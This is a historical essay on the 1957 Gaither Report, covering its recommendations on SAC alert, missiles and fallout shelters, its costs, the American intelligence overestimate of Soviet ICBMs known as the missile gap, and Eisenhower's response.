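The Gaither Report began with SAC's exposure to a surprise attack by bombers, which was already a danger. It recommended that SAC be able to get enough aircraft, "possibly 500", into the air with their weapons between radar detection and attack. SAC could achieve this largely by changing how it operated, with some bombers always armed, fuelled and crewed, and the panel thought that a prompt and aggressive start on such an alert "would cure this defect". The report also asked for modern equipment for the radar chain, longer extensions out to sea so that Soviet bombers could not fly round the ends, and anti-aircraft missiles for SAC's bases.

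The panel wanted protection from ICBMs by late 1959, which would be harder. An attack might leave SAC only minutes to respond, so the panel wanted bombers ready to leave within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on where their bases were. The bombers would need warning to escape in time, so it recommended radars in the far north, possibly at Thule in Greenland and Fairbanks in Alaska, and asked for a "crash program" to provide at least some warning by early 1959. It also wanted to spread the bombers over more military airfields, and possibly commercial ones, and to put many of them in shelters able to withstand 100 to 200 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. About five is enough to wreck an ordinary house. Dispersal would make an attack harder by giving the enemy more targets, and shelters would do so by forcing him to land each warhead closer.

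The panel next asked for more missiles, "to match Russia's expected early ICBM capability". It wanted to raise the planned force of Thor and Jupiter IRBMs from 60 to 240 and have the first overseas by late 1958. It wanted 600 Atlas and Titan ICBMs instead of the planned 80, with the first site working in 1959 and the whole force in place by mid-1963. It also wanted the navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile at least a year before the planned date of 1963, and about three times the six submarines planned for 1965.

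Some of these requests fit the panel's own reasoning better than others. Submarines are hard to find, and hardened ICBMs can survive anything but a close hit, so both could still retaliate after a surprise attack. The panel wanted hardened sites for all the ICBMs except the first group of Atlas missiles. It asked for no such protection for the IRBMs, which would be within range of the shorter-range missiles the Soviet Union already had. The panel valued the fact that IRBMs could be ready sooner than ICBMs. But an unprotected missile near the Soviet border is more useful for striking first, where SAC was already strong, than for striking back, where it was weak.

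As its last high-priority measure, the Gaither Report recommended larger and more mobile forces for limited wars and a national study of when nuclear weapons might be useful in them.

The panel gave "somewhat lower than highest value" to the direct defence of the population. Enemy jamming could blind the radars of American air defences, which were also unlikely to shoot down a low-flying bomber. The panel wanted engineers to correct these two serious faults before the country bought more of the same equipment. It then asked for fallout shelters for the whole country, a system to defend wide areas against ICBMs, and more research on detecting and sinking submarines. The panel wanted to protect civilians for strategic as well as humanitarian reasons. As long as a Soviet attack could kill large numbers of Americans, both the Russians and America's allies might doubt that a president would use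 SAC in response to anything except a direct attack on the United States.

The panel made other recommendations without ranking them or estimating their cost. It wanted clearer lines of command in the Pentagon, where new weapons cut across the boundaries between the armed services. It also suggested supplying NATO with nuclear weapons that would stay in American custody until a war began.

### The bill

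The table below gives the yearly figures, in billions of dollars, from the cost tables in the text printed by the Joint Committee on Defense Production. The panel started from the budget surplus it expected if defence spending stayed at $38 billion and taxes did not change.

| | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrent and offensive forces | 2.87 | 4.56 | 5.04 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 19.09 |
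| Protection of civilians | 1.86 | 4.38 | 6.88 | 6.01 | 6.00 | 25.13 |
| Total new spending | 4.73 | 8.94 | 11.92 | 9.66 | 8.97 | 44.22 |
| Expected surplus without it | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 33.3 |
| Balance with all of it | −1.73 | −4.24 | −5.32 | −1.16 | +1.53 | −10.92 |

In 1961, the most expensive year, defence would cost $49.92 billion, about 31 per cent more than the existing budget. The increase would average 23 per cent over the five years. The panel expected GNP of $490 billion in 1961, so the additional $11.92 billion would take 2.4 per cent of national output, well below the 4 to 8 per cent given in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College. All national security spending, then about 10 per cent of output, would have reached between 11 and 12 per cent. The panel was right that the country could afford the programme, since it had spent 14 per cent during the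 Korean War and 41 per cent at the height of the Second World War.

The panel was more candid about the economic strain of the full programme than about that of the military part. The full programme would need higher taxes, more federal debt, "substantial economies" elsewhere in government and measures against inflation. It would also compete with road-building for steel, cement and labour. The panel said the military measures alone would fit "barely" within existing taxes for the first three years. It projected a surplus of only $130 million in 1959, out of receipts of $76.1 billion, and assumed uninterrupted growth. Federal taxes took about a sixth of GNP, so a one per cent shortfall in output would have cost the Treasury some $760 million, almost six times the surplus. The panel mentioned the possibility of a recession mainly to say that defence spending would then help to sustain employment.

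### Fifty million lives for $25 billion

The panel found no other defence likely to save as many lives for the same money as fallout shelters. A nuclear explosion near the ground throws up radioactive dust, which the wind may carry for hundreds of miles. A shelter with thick walls or a covering of earth keeps out most of the radiation until it has decayed. People outside the blast area would have one to five hours to get under cover, so fallout shelters, unlike blast shelters, did not depend on warning of the attack.

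The estimate was based on a hypothetical medium-sized attack, in which 2,500 megatons hit both military and civilian targets. Without protection, about half of the population would be casualties. Fallout shelters for everyone would cost around $25 billion and prevent nearly half of those casualties. The panel planned for a population of 200 million in 1966, so the attack would cause about 100 million casualties without shelters and more than 50 million with them. That is $125 a person, or roughly $500 for each casualty prevented. More than $10 billion of the total was for equipment and for supplies to last two or three weeks.

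Blast shelters for people nearer the explosions could reduce casualties to about 10 per cent of the population, or 20 million, for another $20 billion to $30 billion. That would save perhaps 30 million more people, at $700 to $1,000 each. Nobody yet knew enough to design such shelters for a whole country, so the panel advised a year of research before any decision.

The $25 billion figure for shelters is hard to reconcile with the budget. It would use up almost all of the $25.13 billion set aside for protecting civilians, which also had to pay for better air defences and a missile defence for cities. In January 1958 Leo Hoegh, the head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, told the National Security Council that shelters would cost $22.5 billion, which would still leave less than $3 billion for everything else. Private owners may have been expected to pay for part of the programme,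 since the panel mentioned a need for private investment. The panel also warned that several of its measures would cost more after 1963.

At the same meeting Gordon Gray, the director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, objected that the government would be telling people it could protect the countryside but not the cities. Killian answered that fallout shelters in a city would protect its people when the bombs fell somewhere else, for example on SAC's bases. Gray was right about an attack on the cities and Killian about an attack elsewhere, but no one could know which the Soviet Union would choose. Gray also pointed out that no one knew much about whether people could live for two weeks with 10 to 20 square feet each.

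The panel never estimated how much its military measures would reduce the chance of war, so their value can't be compared directly with that of shelters. Shelters would prevent nearly half of the casualties in a war, so the military measures would save as many people only if they cut the chance of war by nearly half. Because they cost less, $19 billion against $25 billion, they would save as many people per dollar if they cut it by a little under 40 per cent. They might have done so, since a SAC that could survive an attack might have removed most of a Soviet leader's reason to launch one. But it would have done much less to prevent an accidental war.

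City-dwellers would have had the full benefit of their $125 fallout shelters for perhaps ten years. The panel suggested taking about five years to build them, so the work would have finished in 1963 at the earliest. It also projected that the attacks possible after 1970 or 1975 could kill almost everyone in the cities, even people in blast shelters.

### "Too few solid facts"

The panel reported that the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bombs and made no jet engines in 1946, had since built 1,500 long-range bombers of an early type that it was replacing with jets, 10,000 jet fighters and at least 250 new long-range submarines. It had also produced enough nuclear material for at least 1,500 weapons, and the panel judged that it had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development". The panel added in a footnote that none of the numbers was exact, but that the available data established their approximate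 size well.

Five pages later the Security Resources Panel complained that "we have too few solid facts" for essential knowledge of Soviet capabilities and how they were changing. Both statements can be true, because analysts may have a fair count of the aircraft and submarines a country already has without knowing how quickly it will build a new weapon. But the timetable, the date of 1959 and the request for 600 ICBMs all depended on the Soviet ICBM, the weapon the panel knew least about. The panel wrote in the main text that the Soviet Union "may be able" to launch an ICBM attack by 1959, and in the appendix that it "will probably" have a significant capability by then.

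War Room calls the report the epitome of worst-case planning. That description fits the missile forecast better than the whole report, since the panel acknowledged that Soviet factories had recently produced few long-range jet bombers and that a surprise attack could cripple the Soviet bomber force as well as SAC. Some of the panel's requests also made sense without assuming the worst case. Bombers that could not take off in time were a weakness whether the Soviet Union built ten ICBMs or a thousand, and the remedy was mostly training and routine. Radar to detect missiles would be useful against even a small force. The case for 600 American ICBMs by 1963 depended far more on how many the Soviet Union built.

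The panel did ask for more intelligence, the obvious way to find that number. It urged the government to use every available means of collecting facts, "even if some risks have to be taken". This probably referred at least in part to flights over Soviet territory, which the CIA's U-2 spy planes had begun in 1956. But the panel listed intelligence among its "related concerns", outside the ranked measures and their $44 billion. It thought there was no time, and it did not suggest delaying the larger missile orders until better information was available, or reducing them if that information was reassuring.

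It gave arms control even less space. A single sentence after the timetable says that the four periods show the "great importance of a continuing attempt" to reach a dependable agreement on limiting armaments. Elsewhere the panel hoped that a stronger and more confident alliance might bring the Soviet Union to accept "safe arms control and regulation". The Joint Committee on Defense Production wrote in its 1976 foreword that the report "entirely neglected" the potential of arms control. The committee overlooked these two remarks, but the panel named no weapon to limit, proposed no terms and did not explain how either side would check that the other was complying. It called the moment favourable for negotiation in one place, but did not say there what the United States should ask for or offer.

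## How wrong was the missile forecast, and why?

In mid-1961, well into the period the Gaither panel had called critical, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies had calculated it could have 500 missiles in place by about then, and in February 1960 they still expected 140 to 200 launchers. They discovered the mistake only in the summer of 1961.

The panel was also wrong to expect the Soviet Union to have a significant ICBM force before the United States. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the former diplomat Greg Thielmann points out that the first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one went on duty. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. But the panel had not simply copied its date from the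 intelligence agencies. In CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), the agencies tentatively brought the first Soviet missiles forward to 1959 "or possibly even earlier", but they did so only on 12 November, five days after the panel presented its report.

### The estimates and the outcome

The table compares the main estimates with the number of Soviet launchers in place. The 1957 and 1958 figures are for missiles with trained troops at finished sites, and those from 1960 on are for launchers. The February 1960 figures and the number of launchers in place come from a history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The August 1960 figures come from a CIA briefing note of May 1961, and the June 1961 figures from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

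| Estimate | Figure | Separate air force figure | Launchers in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | None | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | 100 missiles in 1960, 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 | None | 4 in mid-1960, 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 | 185 | 4 |
| August 1960 | 150 in mid-1961 (CIA), 50 (army and navy) | 200 | 4 |
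| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 | At least 120 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at that time | Dissent, expecting faster growth | 4 in mid-1961 |

Accounts differ on where the figure of 500 came from. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, traces it to the estimate of 12 November 1957 in a chapter on the missile gap that Bird and Bird also reprint. But in the summary of that estimate, the agencies credited the Soviet Union with only about ten prototypes, and they called even this tentative until they had finished a special estimate on the ICBM. The 500 appears in that special estimate, which they finished in December. Thielmann attributes the figure to the air force alone and says the CIA's was 100 by 1960. The December estimate, which the CIA has released, contradicts him. All the participating agencies accepted both numbers, with 100 missiles as a step on the way to 500. The dissents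 concerned only the missile's range and the start of testing.

Historians also disagree slightly about how few missiles there were. Thielmann counts two at the end of 1960, while Kaplan and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, both give four. Parkinson and Potter, relying on the CIA's later analysis of the whole Soviet programme, count four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. Thielmann's figure is compatible with four by mid-1961 but harder to reconcile with four in mid-1960, unless that earlier count includes launchers at the test range, from which the Soviet Union could have fired a few missiles in an emergency. Four is the best figure for mid-1961, and none of these writers gives a higher one.

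The figure of 500 was therefore more than a hundred times the force in place in mid-1961, and the forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies were also still overestimating Soviet bombers. In November 1957 they thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1960, but in June 1961 they counted about 150.

### How a capability became a forecast

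Neither of the first two estimates was strictly a forecast. In a footnote to the August 1958 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies warned that they had chosen the numbers "arbitrarily" to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate what the Soviet Union would probably need or stockpile. But in the main text they wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable force "at the earliest practicable date".

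The December 1957 wording was worse. The agencies defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles and wrote that they believed the Soviet Union would seek a substantial capability as rapidly as possible. Anyone who put the two statements together would reasonably have taken 500 as a prediction.

Readers then compared the Soviet figure with American plans. According to Kaplan, the United States had scheduled 24 Atlas missiles for 1960 and 65 for 1961. The "gap" was therefore the difference between the most missiles the Soviet Union could have and the number the United States planned to have. In his 1968 review for the CIA, Howard Stoertz listed such public comparisons among the causes of the crisis and concluded that the estimates had contributed to it without causing it. That conclusion is a little generous to the agencies, since they had themselves blurred the distinction between what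 a country could do and what it planned to do.

In January 1960 the new secretary of defence, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviet Union would probably do. A year earlier his predecessor had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. At a Senate hearing on 29 January, Lyndon Johnson asked why the basis of the estimates had changed. Allen Dulles replied that the agencies had not simply changed the basis, because they also had better evidence of Soviet programmes. But the February estimate still put the probable number of Soviet launchers in mid-1961 at 140 to 200. Confusing what the Soviet Union could do with what it intended to do explains much of the alarm of 1957 and 1958, but very little of the error of 1960.

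That error came from assuming that the Soviet force would grow steadily. The agencies supposed that about ten missiles were ready on 1 January 1960, and they forecast 35 launchers in mid-1960, 140 to 200 a year later and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the range corresponded to the output of one factory and the high end to the output of two. The real force stayed at four launchers for a year and had reached only 91 by mid-1963.

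The agencies had no evidence of how many missiles any factory was making. They admitted in a second estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, from the spring of 1960, that an "exhaustive re-examination" had failed to establish a production rate or to identify a single operational site beyond the test range. They still believed that series production was under way, because nearly three years had passed since the first tests, most of the tests had succeeded, and the pace of testing had risen since early 1959. They wrote that this made Khrushchev's claim to be mass-producing ICBMs more credible. But a successful test programme shows only that a country could begin production.

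### Searching for missiles that were not there

When the agencies found no missile bases, they had to decide whether none existed or they had missed them. Stoertz records their conclusion that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. This is logically correct, but the agencies applied it for three years while several kinds of expected evidence failed to appear, and each absence should have lowered their estimate more than it did.

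The slow pace of testing was the first warning that the forecast might be wrong. American radar and other sensors could detect almost every successful long-range flight, and by the summer of 1958 they had picked up no more than six. The CIA consulted a panel of missile experts named after Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. In November 1958 the panel expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but when it met again in August 1959 there had been 15. It sensibly concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. Yet it still allowed for as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962, so it had revised the timing of the Soviet build-up much more than the size of the force.

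The missing construction work was stronger evidence. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied guided missiles, used information from American contractors to work out what a force of 500 missiles would require. According to Parkinson and Potter, he concluded that it would take numerous factories and up to half a million construction workers. Even the secretive Soviet Union would have had great difficulty hiding that many workers and their trains, cement and housing.

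In early 1960 a group from several agencies examined about 95 places where the air force or others suspected missile bases. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated none of the others probable and four possible, could not decide on twelve, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. A former analyst at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, recalls in the agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the group's chairman gave Dulles this result in the spring, and that it contradicted the then-current estimate of 35 launchers by mid-1960. A permanent group then reviewed the suspected sites again, at about six a day.

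The bomber gap had been easier to settle, because analysts could find positive evidence of the true rate of production. According to Kaplan, CIA economists studied photographs of the tail numbers on Soviet Bison bombers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building in batches of five rather than the ten the air force had assumed, so it was producing about half as many bombers as officially estimated. Analysts couldn't use this method to count ICBMs, because no American had seen a Soviet one.

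As late as June 1961, the agencies had what they considered reasonably good evidence of two to four operational missile complexes, and from this they inferred that 10 to 15 existed, with 50 to 100 launchers in total. They said openly that this estimate depended on their sense of the programme's pace and their judgement of how much they had probably missed.

The agencies might have avoided much of this by declining to give a number. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the national estimates, wrote in an unpublished briefing note of February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". He thought the ICBM was too important to pass over, because officials planning American forces needed a figure. But a range such as 140 to 200 looks like a measurement with a margin of error. The estimators could have given planners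 several possible forces and the evidence that would distinguish them. They came close to this in August 1960, when they charted three rival projections.

British intelligence estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately from very similar, perhaps identical, raw material, so poor evidence did not make such a large American overestimate inevitable. The estimates differed mainly because British and American analysts made different assumptions about the Soviet Union. The British assumptions about ICBMs happened to be closer to the truth, but the British did not have a generally better method, since their estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles were poor for most of the same period.

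### The air force and Khrushchev

The American air force clearly stood to gain from a large Soviet missile force, which would justify more American bombers and missiles. Bird and Bird write that the most extreme exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit from them. In August 1960 the air force projected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the CIA projected 400 and the army and navy projected 200. In June 1961 the air force expected about 1,450 launchers by 1966.

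Contractors had an interest too. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, joined Senator Stuart Symington in telling Dulles that his own staff were misleading him about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had tested.

But the other agencies share the blame. They also accepted the figure of 500, and the range they agreed on in February 1960 included the air force's figure of 185 for mid-1961. The army and navy had interests of their own, because a smaller Soviet missile force weakened the air force's claim on the budget. Yet their estimate of "a few" launchers in June 1961 was the best that any agency made, which suggests that an agency's interests are a poor guide to whether its estimate is right.

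Kaplan thinks the air force took its old forecast of 500 Soviet bombers and changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs". This is plausible, since the agencies admitted that the number was arbitrary, but the December estimate gives no reason for choosing it. He is more convincing when he argues that both forecasts assumed the Soviet Union wanted a force large enough to destroy America's ability to retaliate. This assumption survived the failure of the bomber forecast, and few people asked whether it had caused the error. James Walsh, the air force's intelligence chief, held to it most firmly, arguing in February 1960 that Moscow wanted decisive superiority and would not be content with deterrence.

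Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and he later boasted that its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact. Thielmann reports that when Khrushchev's son asked him why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

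Khrushchev may also have known how well his bluff was working. At a discussion recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados said Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American army colonel on the staff of the Joint Chiefs who had access to the national estimates. But the bluff can only have reinforced the agencies' error, because they had settled on a forecast of 500 missiles more than a year before Khrushchev claimed to be mass-producing them.

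### A rocket too large to be a good weapon

The Soviet Union built a working ICBM but chose to deploy very few. Stoertz inferred from what followed that Soviet leaders made this decision some time in 1958. He concluded that they had settled for a small force of R-7s, the type of rocket that launched Sputnik, while they continued work on a second generation. The number of deployed missiles therefore stayed low until the newer ones began to enter service in 1962.

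The reason was the rocket's design. The R-7 weighed about 500,000 pounds and needed enormous support facilities. It burned its fuel with liquid oxygen, which was too cold to keep in the tanks for long, so crews had to fill it shortly before firing. These were serious drawbacks in a missile that had to be ready to fire at short notice and that an enemy might try to destroy on the ground. They mattered little for space launches, which engineers can schedule weeks ahead, and the R-7 went on to serve the Soviet space programme well. The missile that succeeded it, which the Americans called the SS-7, was smaller and used fuel that could be stored.

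In August 1958, American analysts had some evidence that the Soviet ICBM carried a payload of 5,000 pounds. They preferred an estimate of 2,000 pounds, partly because a missile big enough to carry the heavier payload would be very difficult to transport and operate. By 1960 they believed that the warhead weighed 6,000 pounds. They had drawn the wrong conclusion from these difficulties, which might have led them to doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy many of the missiles. Their spring 1960 estimate listed storable fuel and less bulk among the likely features of a successor, but they did not consider that Moscow might wait for it.

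Money was the other reason. Timothy Naftali, a historian who has worked on Soviet records, told the same JFK Library audience that Khrushchev decided in late 1959, after visiting the United States, that the Soviet Union was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was discussing how many storeys to build on blocks of flats whose balconies kept collapsing. Khrushchev chose to cut conventional forces and invest in newer missiles that would take years to arrive. In Naftali's account, he knowingly accepted being behind and bluffed for fear that the United States would exploit the weakness. Stoertz inferred an earlier decision, to limit the R-7 in 1958, but the two accounts are compatible, since that limit would have left room for a wider shift in spending a year later.

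On 24 October 1960 the new missile, the SS-7, exploded at Tyuratam during its first launch, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and killing or injuring hundreds of others. Moscow announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash. The test range closed for three months, and American analysts only gradually worked out what had happened, partly from the unusual number of aircraft flying to the area.

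### Aircraft, satellites and a spy

The U-2 spy plane took detailed photographs, but only of what lay near its path. It found the launch site at Tyuratam in August 1957, just before the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test. The 24 flights missed most of the areas where missiles might be deployed, and Day notes that air force analysts could always suppose there were more missiles in the territory the cameras had missed. Eisenhower, worried about Soviet protests and the prospects for arms control, suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 as it flew to photograph several places, including Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviets were building a base for the R-7. The flights over Soviet territory then ended.

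The solution was to photograph nearly everything, even at lower quality. The Corona satellites took pictures from orbit and sent the film back to Earth in a capsule. The fourteenth attempt, in August 1960, was the first full success and produced more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. Its pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's and gave no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. The next successful flight, in December, photographed Plesetsk. Photographs from June and July 1961 revealed two ICBM complexes, and other photographs showed that suspected sites either had no missiles or were in the early stages of construction.

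Photographs could rule out a large missile force only if they covered enough territory. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten missile complexes, the low end of the June 1961 estimate, scattered at random over the suitable territory. If photographs covered a tenth of that territory, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in three (0.9 to the tenth power). If they covered half, it would be about one in a thousand. Finding no complexes in half the territory would therefore almost rule out a force that large, but a single complex would be missed half the time. Even good photographs could not show how many missiles a factory was making or what Soviet leaders planned to build next.

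Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, could report on Soviet plans. He contacted American and British intelligence in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. The next month the CIA circulated his statement that Khrushchev's great ICBM force was a bluff and that hardly any of it existed. He added that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because its whole economy was working towards them. Over two years he supplied about 5,000 pages of Russian documents, including a secret journal of the missile forces that explained how their units worked. But he was a single source, reporting largely what senior officers believed, and he could not rule out missiles hidden in Siberia's forests. The agencies did not accept his account on its own, and in June 1961 they still estimated 50 to 100 launchers.

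Each source made the others more believable. Penkovsky's report offered a reason the satellites were finding so little, and the tests of the SS-7, which resumed in February 1961, explained why the Soviet Union might have stopped at a handful of R-7s. In early September the Hyland panel concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which Stoertz later called still somewhat high. They acknowledged in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* that most of the Soviet ability to attack the United States lay in bombers and submarine-launched missiles, and that the ICBMs posed "only a limited threat" to American nuclear forces. Day dates the final proof to a satellite flight at the end of the year.

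### Bombers that were still exposed

The missile forecast was wrong, but that did not refute the panel's other main finding, that SAC's bombers could not leave the ground in time. SAC's own take-off times and RAND's earlier study supported it, and neither depended on the number of Soviet missiles.

The number of Soviet launchers did determine how dangerous the weakness was. In 1960 the agencies assumed that 70 to 85 per cent of Soviet ICBMs would be in working order in 1961, and that 55 to 65 per cent of those would reach their target areas. On those figures, four launchers firing once would have delivered about two warheads against some thirty SAC bases in the United States. As late as June 1961 the agencies believed the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, which they judged might be enough to attack every operational SAC base with missiles alone.

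Soviet bombers were a more serious threat to those bases than the ICBMs. In June 1961 the agencies thought that about 200 bombers could reach North America in a first attack and return home. Radar would have given more warning of bombers than of missiles, but the panel had complained that SAC could not use even that much warning.

The agencies had never thought an attack likely. In November 1957, when they moved their forecast for the first Soviet ICBMs up to 1959, they also wrote that Soviet leaders respected American nuclear power and were unlikely to start a general war in the next five years. That judgement proved far more accurate than their estimates of missile numbers. The air force's intelligence chief accepted it, although he disagreed with his colleagues about how bold Moscow would become.

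## What did the government do with the report, and was the alarm worth it?

Eisenhower had to respond to the Gaither Report nearly four years before American intelligence could show that the report's missile forecast was wrong. He took the panel's advice on getting SAC's bombers off the ground faster, but bought far fewer missiles than it recommended and refused the national shelter programme. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, built the large missile force and kept adding to it after intelligence showed there was no gap.

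### The meeting of 7 November

The panel's presentations left the National Security Council little time for discussion, and Eisenhower apologised for it. According to the minutes, he first asked how much of the national product Americans would accept giving to defence over several years, and whether the panel wanted economic controls. His administration had abolished controls as soon as it took office, believing that the economy would grow faster without them. But he now said that if the country was going to need them, it had better impose them promptly. McCloy doubted that improving SAC and the air defences would require controls, but the note-taker understood him to think that shelters might.

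Eisenhower also told the council that it must neither panic nor become complacent. Three days earlier, according to a record the State Department later published, he had told the panel's leaders why panic worried him. Democracies apparently made such efforts only in a crisis, he said, and he thought that was the wrong way to govern. Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, but it was very hard to get them to accept an indefinite one. Somebody had recently advised him to call for a spurt of activity instead of describing a problem that would last forty years. He thought that would give a false picture, because the country had to carry the load until the Soviet Union, which lasted another 34 years, changed internally.

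Eisenhower's real disagreement with the panel was about timing. The panel wanted a rush to head off a period of vulnerability that it expected to begin in 1959. Eisenhower expected aircraft to remain the main weapon for five years, during which the United States could strike the heavier blow, and he thought the critical period would come after that. If he was right, a crash programme would use up money and public patience on the first missiles when better ones were on the way.

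Secretary Dulles objected that the panel had dealt only with the military side of the contest. He said the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was more powerful than it had ever been in peacetime, and had made no appreciable gains since, despite its new nuclear weapons. He warned that if the United States spent so much on arms and shelters that nothing remained for economic competition, it could lose the cold war while preparing for a war that might never come. And if it built shelters that its allies could not afford, "we could surely write off all of our European Allies". His history was a fair warning against judging the whole contest by counting weapons, but it did not address the panel's fear of a surprise attack on SAC. Dulles endorsed the deterrent "most emphatically" and wanted to preserve it at all costs.

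Eisenhower remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme, whatever it did to the people, but that an American government could not. He ended by saying it would be interesting to see how long the morning's discussion stayed secret. The council assigned each recommendation to a department, with comments due by 15 December, and asked the secretary of defence, Neil McElroy, to show how far the 1959 programmes could carry out the panel's conclusions. That instruction probably helped the panel's case more than the presentation had, because the Pentagon now had to respond to every item.

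### The private briefing and preventive war

Fifteen people then went to the president's office, where Sprague presented his finding on SAC's take-off times. He added that stronger Soviet defences made it harder for bombers to reach their targets. He said fallout would partly offset this, because the weapons on a bomber shot down over Soviet territory would still explode and spread fallout there.

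According to some accounts, members of the panel raised the idea of preventive war. The council's official summary of the private meeting records Sprague's briefing, a question from Dulles and the president's thanks, but doesn't mention preventive war. The summary is short, though, and a member could easily have raised the idea without its being recorded there. Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, wrote a separate memorandum of the meeting, and Dulles discussed the report with Eisenhower again that day, according to the State Department.

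LeMay's plan to strike first if he saw Soviet bombers massing was pre-emption, an attack on an enemy who is about to attack. It is easy to confuse with preventive war, which starts when no attack is imminent. The accounts may well be right about what an individual said, but they are not evidence of what the panel recommended.

### What the Pentagon would pay for

The panel's proposals reached a Defense Department that was planning cuts. On 14 November, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 345th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), officers said the $38 billion limit would reduce the army from 18 divisions to 14 and SAC from 50 wings of aircraft to 43 by June 1959. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary, then told the council that the panel's top-priority measures would add $2.8 billion in the 1959 fiscal year, which began in July 1958, and the next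 group $1.86 billion. These figures are almost exactly the panel's own, so the Pentagon had probably copied them instead of making its own estimates.

The armed services also had requests. Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, and Robert Anderson, the treasury secretary, added up the extras mentioned that morning and got about $4.8 billion in new authority to commit money. Eisenhower remarked wryly that such authority soon turned into spending. The economy was weakening. Raymond Saulnier, the president's chief economic adviser, expected receipts of about $72.8 billion for 1958 and called earlier hopes of $76 billion quite unrealistic. The panel had counted on $76.1 billion in 1959, and the surplus that was supposed to pay for its most urgent measures was already disappearing.

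Eisenhower did not want to order missiles in large numbers until tests had proved them. He had also rejected proposals for a "Manhattan project for missiles", which would have taken development away from the separate services. He told the panel's leaders about these proposals on 4 November. His advisers had told him five years earlier, and had just told him again, that missile development was so embedded in the services that moving it would cause delay.

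Eisenhower did accept that spending had to rise. On 7 January 1958 he asked Congress for $1.26 billion in new money for the current year and the transfer of another $110 million, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles* reported. The first item on his list was SAC's facilities for alert and dispersal. In his budget message he put military spending for 1959 at $39.8 billion, which was $1.8 billion above the old limit. The panel had wanted an extra $4.73 billion for that year.

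Even the $1.8 billion overstates the panel's share. The State Department's *Minutes of Cabinet Meeting* for 3 January lists SAC's alert, missile detection and faster missile work among the purposes of the increase, but also satellites, the size of the forces, and a reform of military pay, which Quarles had estimated, with related matters, at some $700 million a year. A rough scan of a National Security Council paper from late November shows that the Pentagon had by then dropped its plans to withdraw troops from Korea and Europe, so some of the new money went to cancelling old cuts.

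The Pentagon's spending plans kept growing, and in November 1958 it proposed to spend $41.6 billion in 1960, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. The panel's top-priority measures would have taken that year's spending to $42.6 billion, and its full programme to $46.9 billion. About a year after the report, the Pentagon's proposal was therefore only $1 billion below the smaller figure, though it did not always plan to buy what the panel had recommended.

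### The shelters refused, the bombers on alert

Shelters were the largest item, and the council debated them on 16 January 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records that Leo Hoegh, the civil defence chief, asked for $750 million to begin. Almost everyone else resisted. Dulles thought it very hard to keep up an offensive and a defensive mood at once, and feared that building shelters would show the public that its leaders had lost faith in deterrence. McElroy said that city people paid most of the taxes but would get no protection from blast. He thought they would support a large programme only if the administration gave them "a terrific scare".

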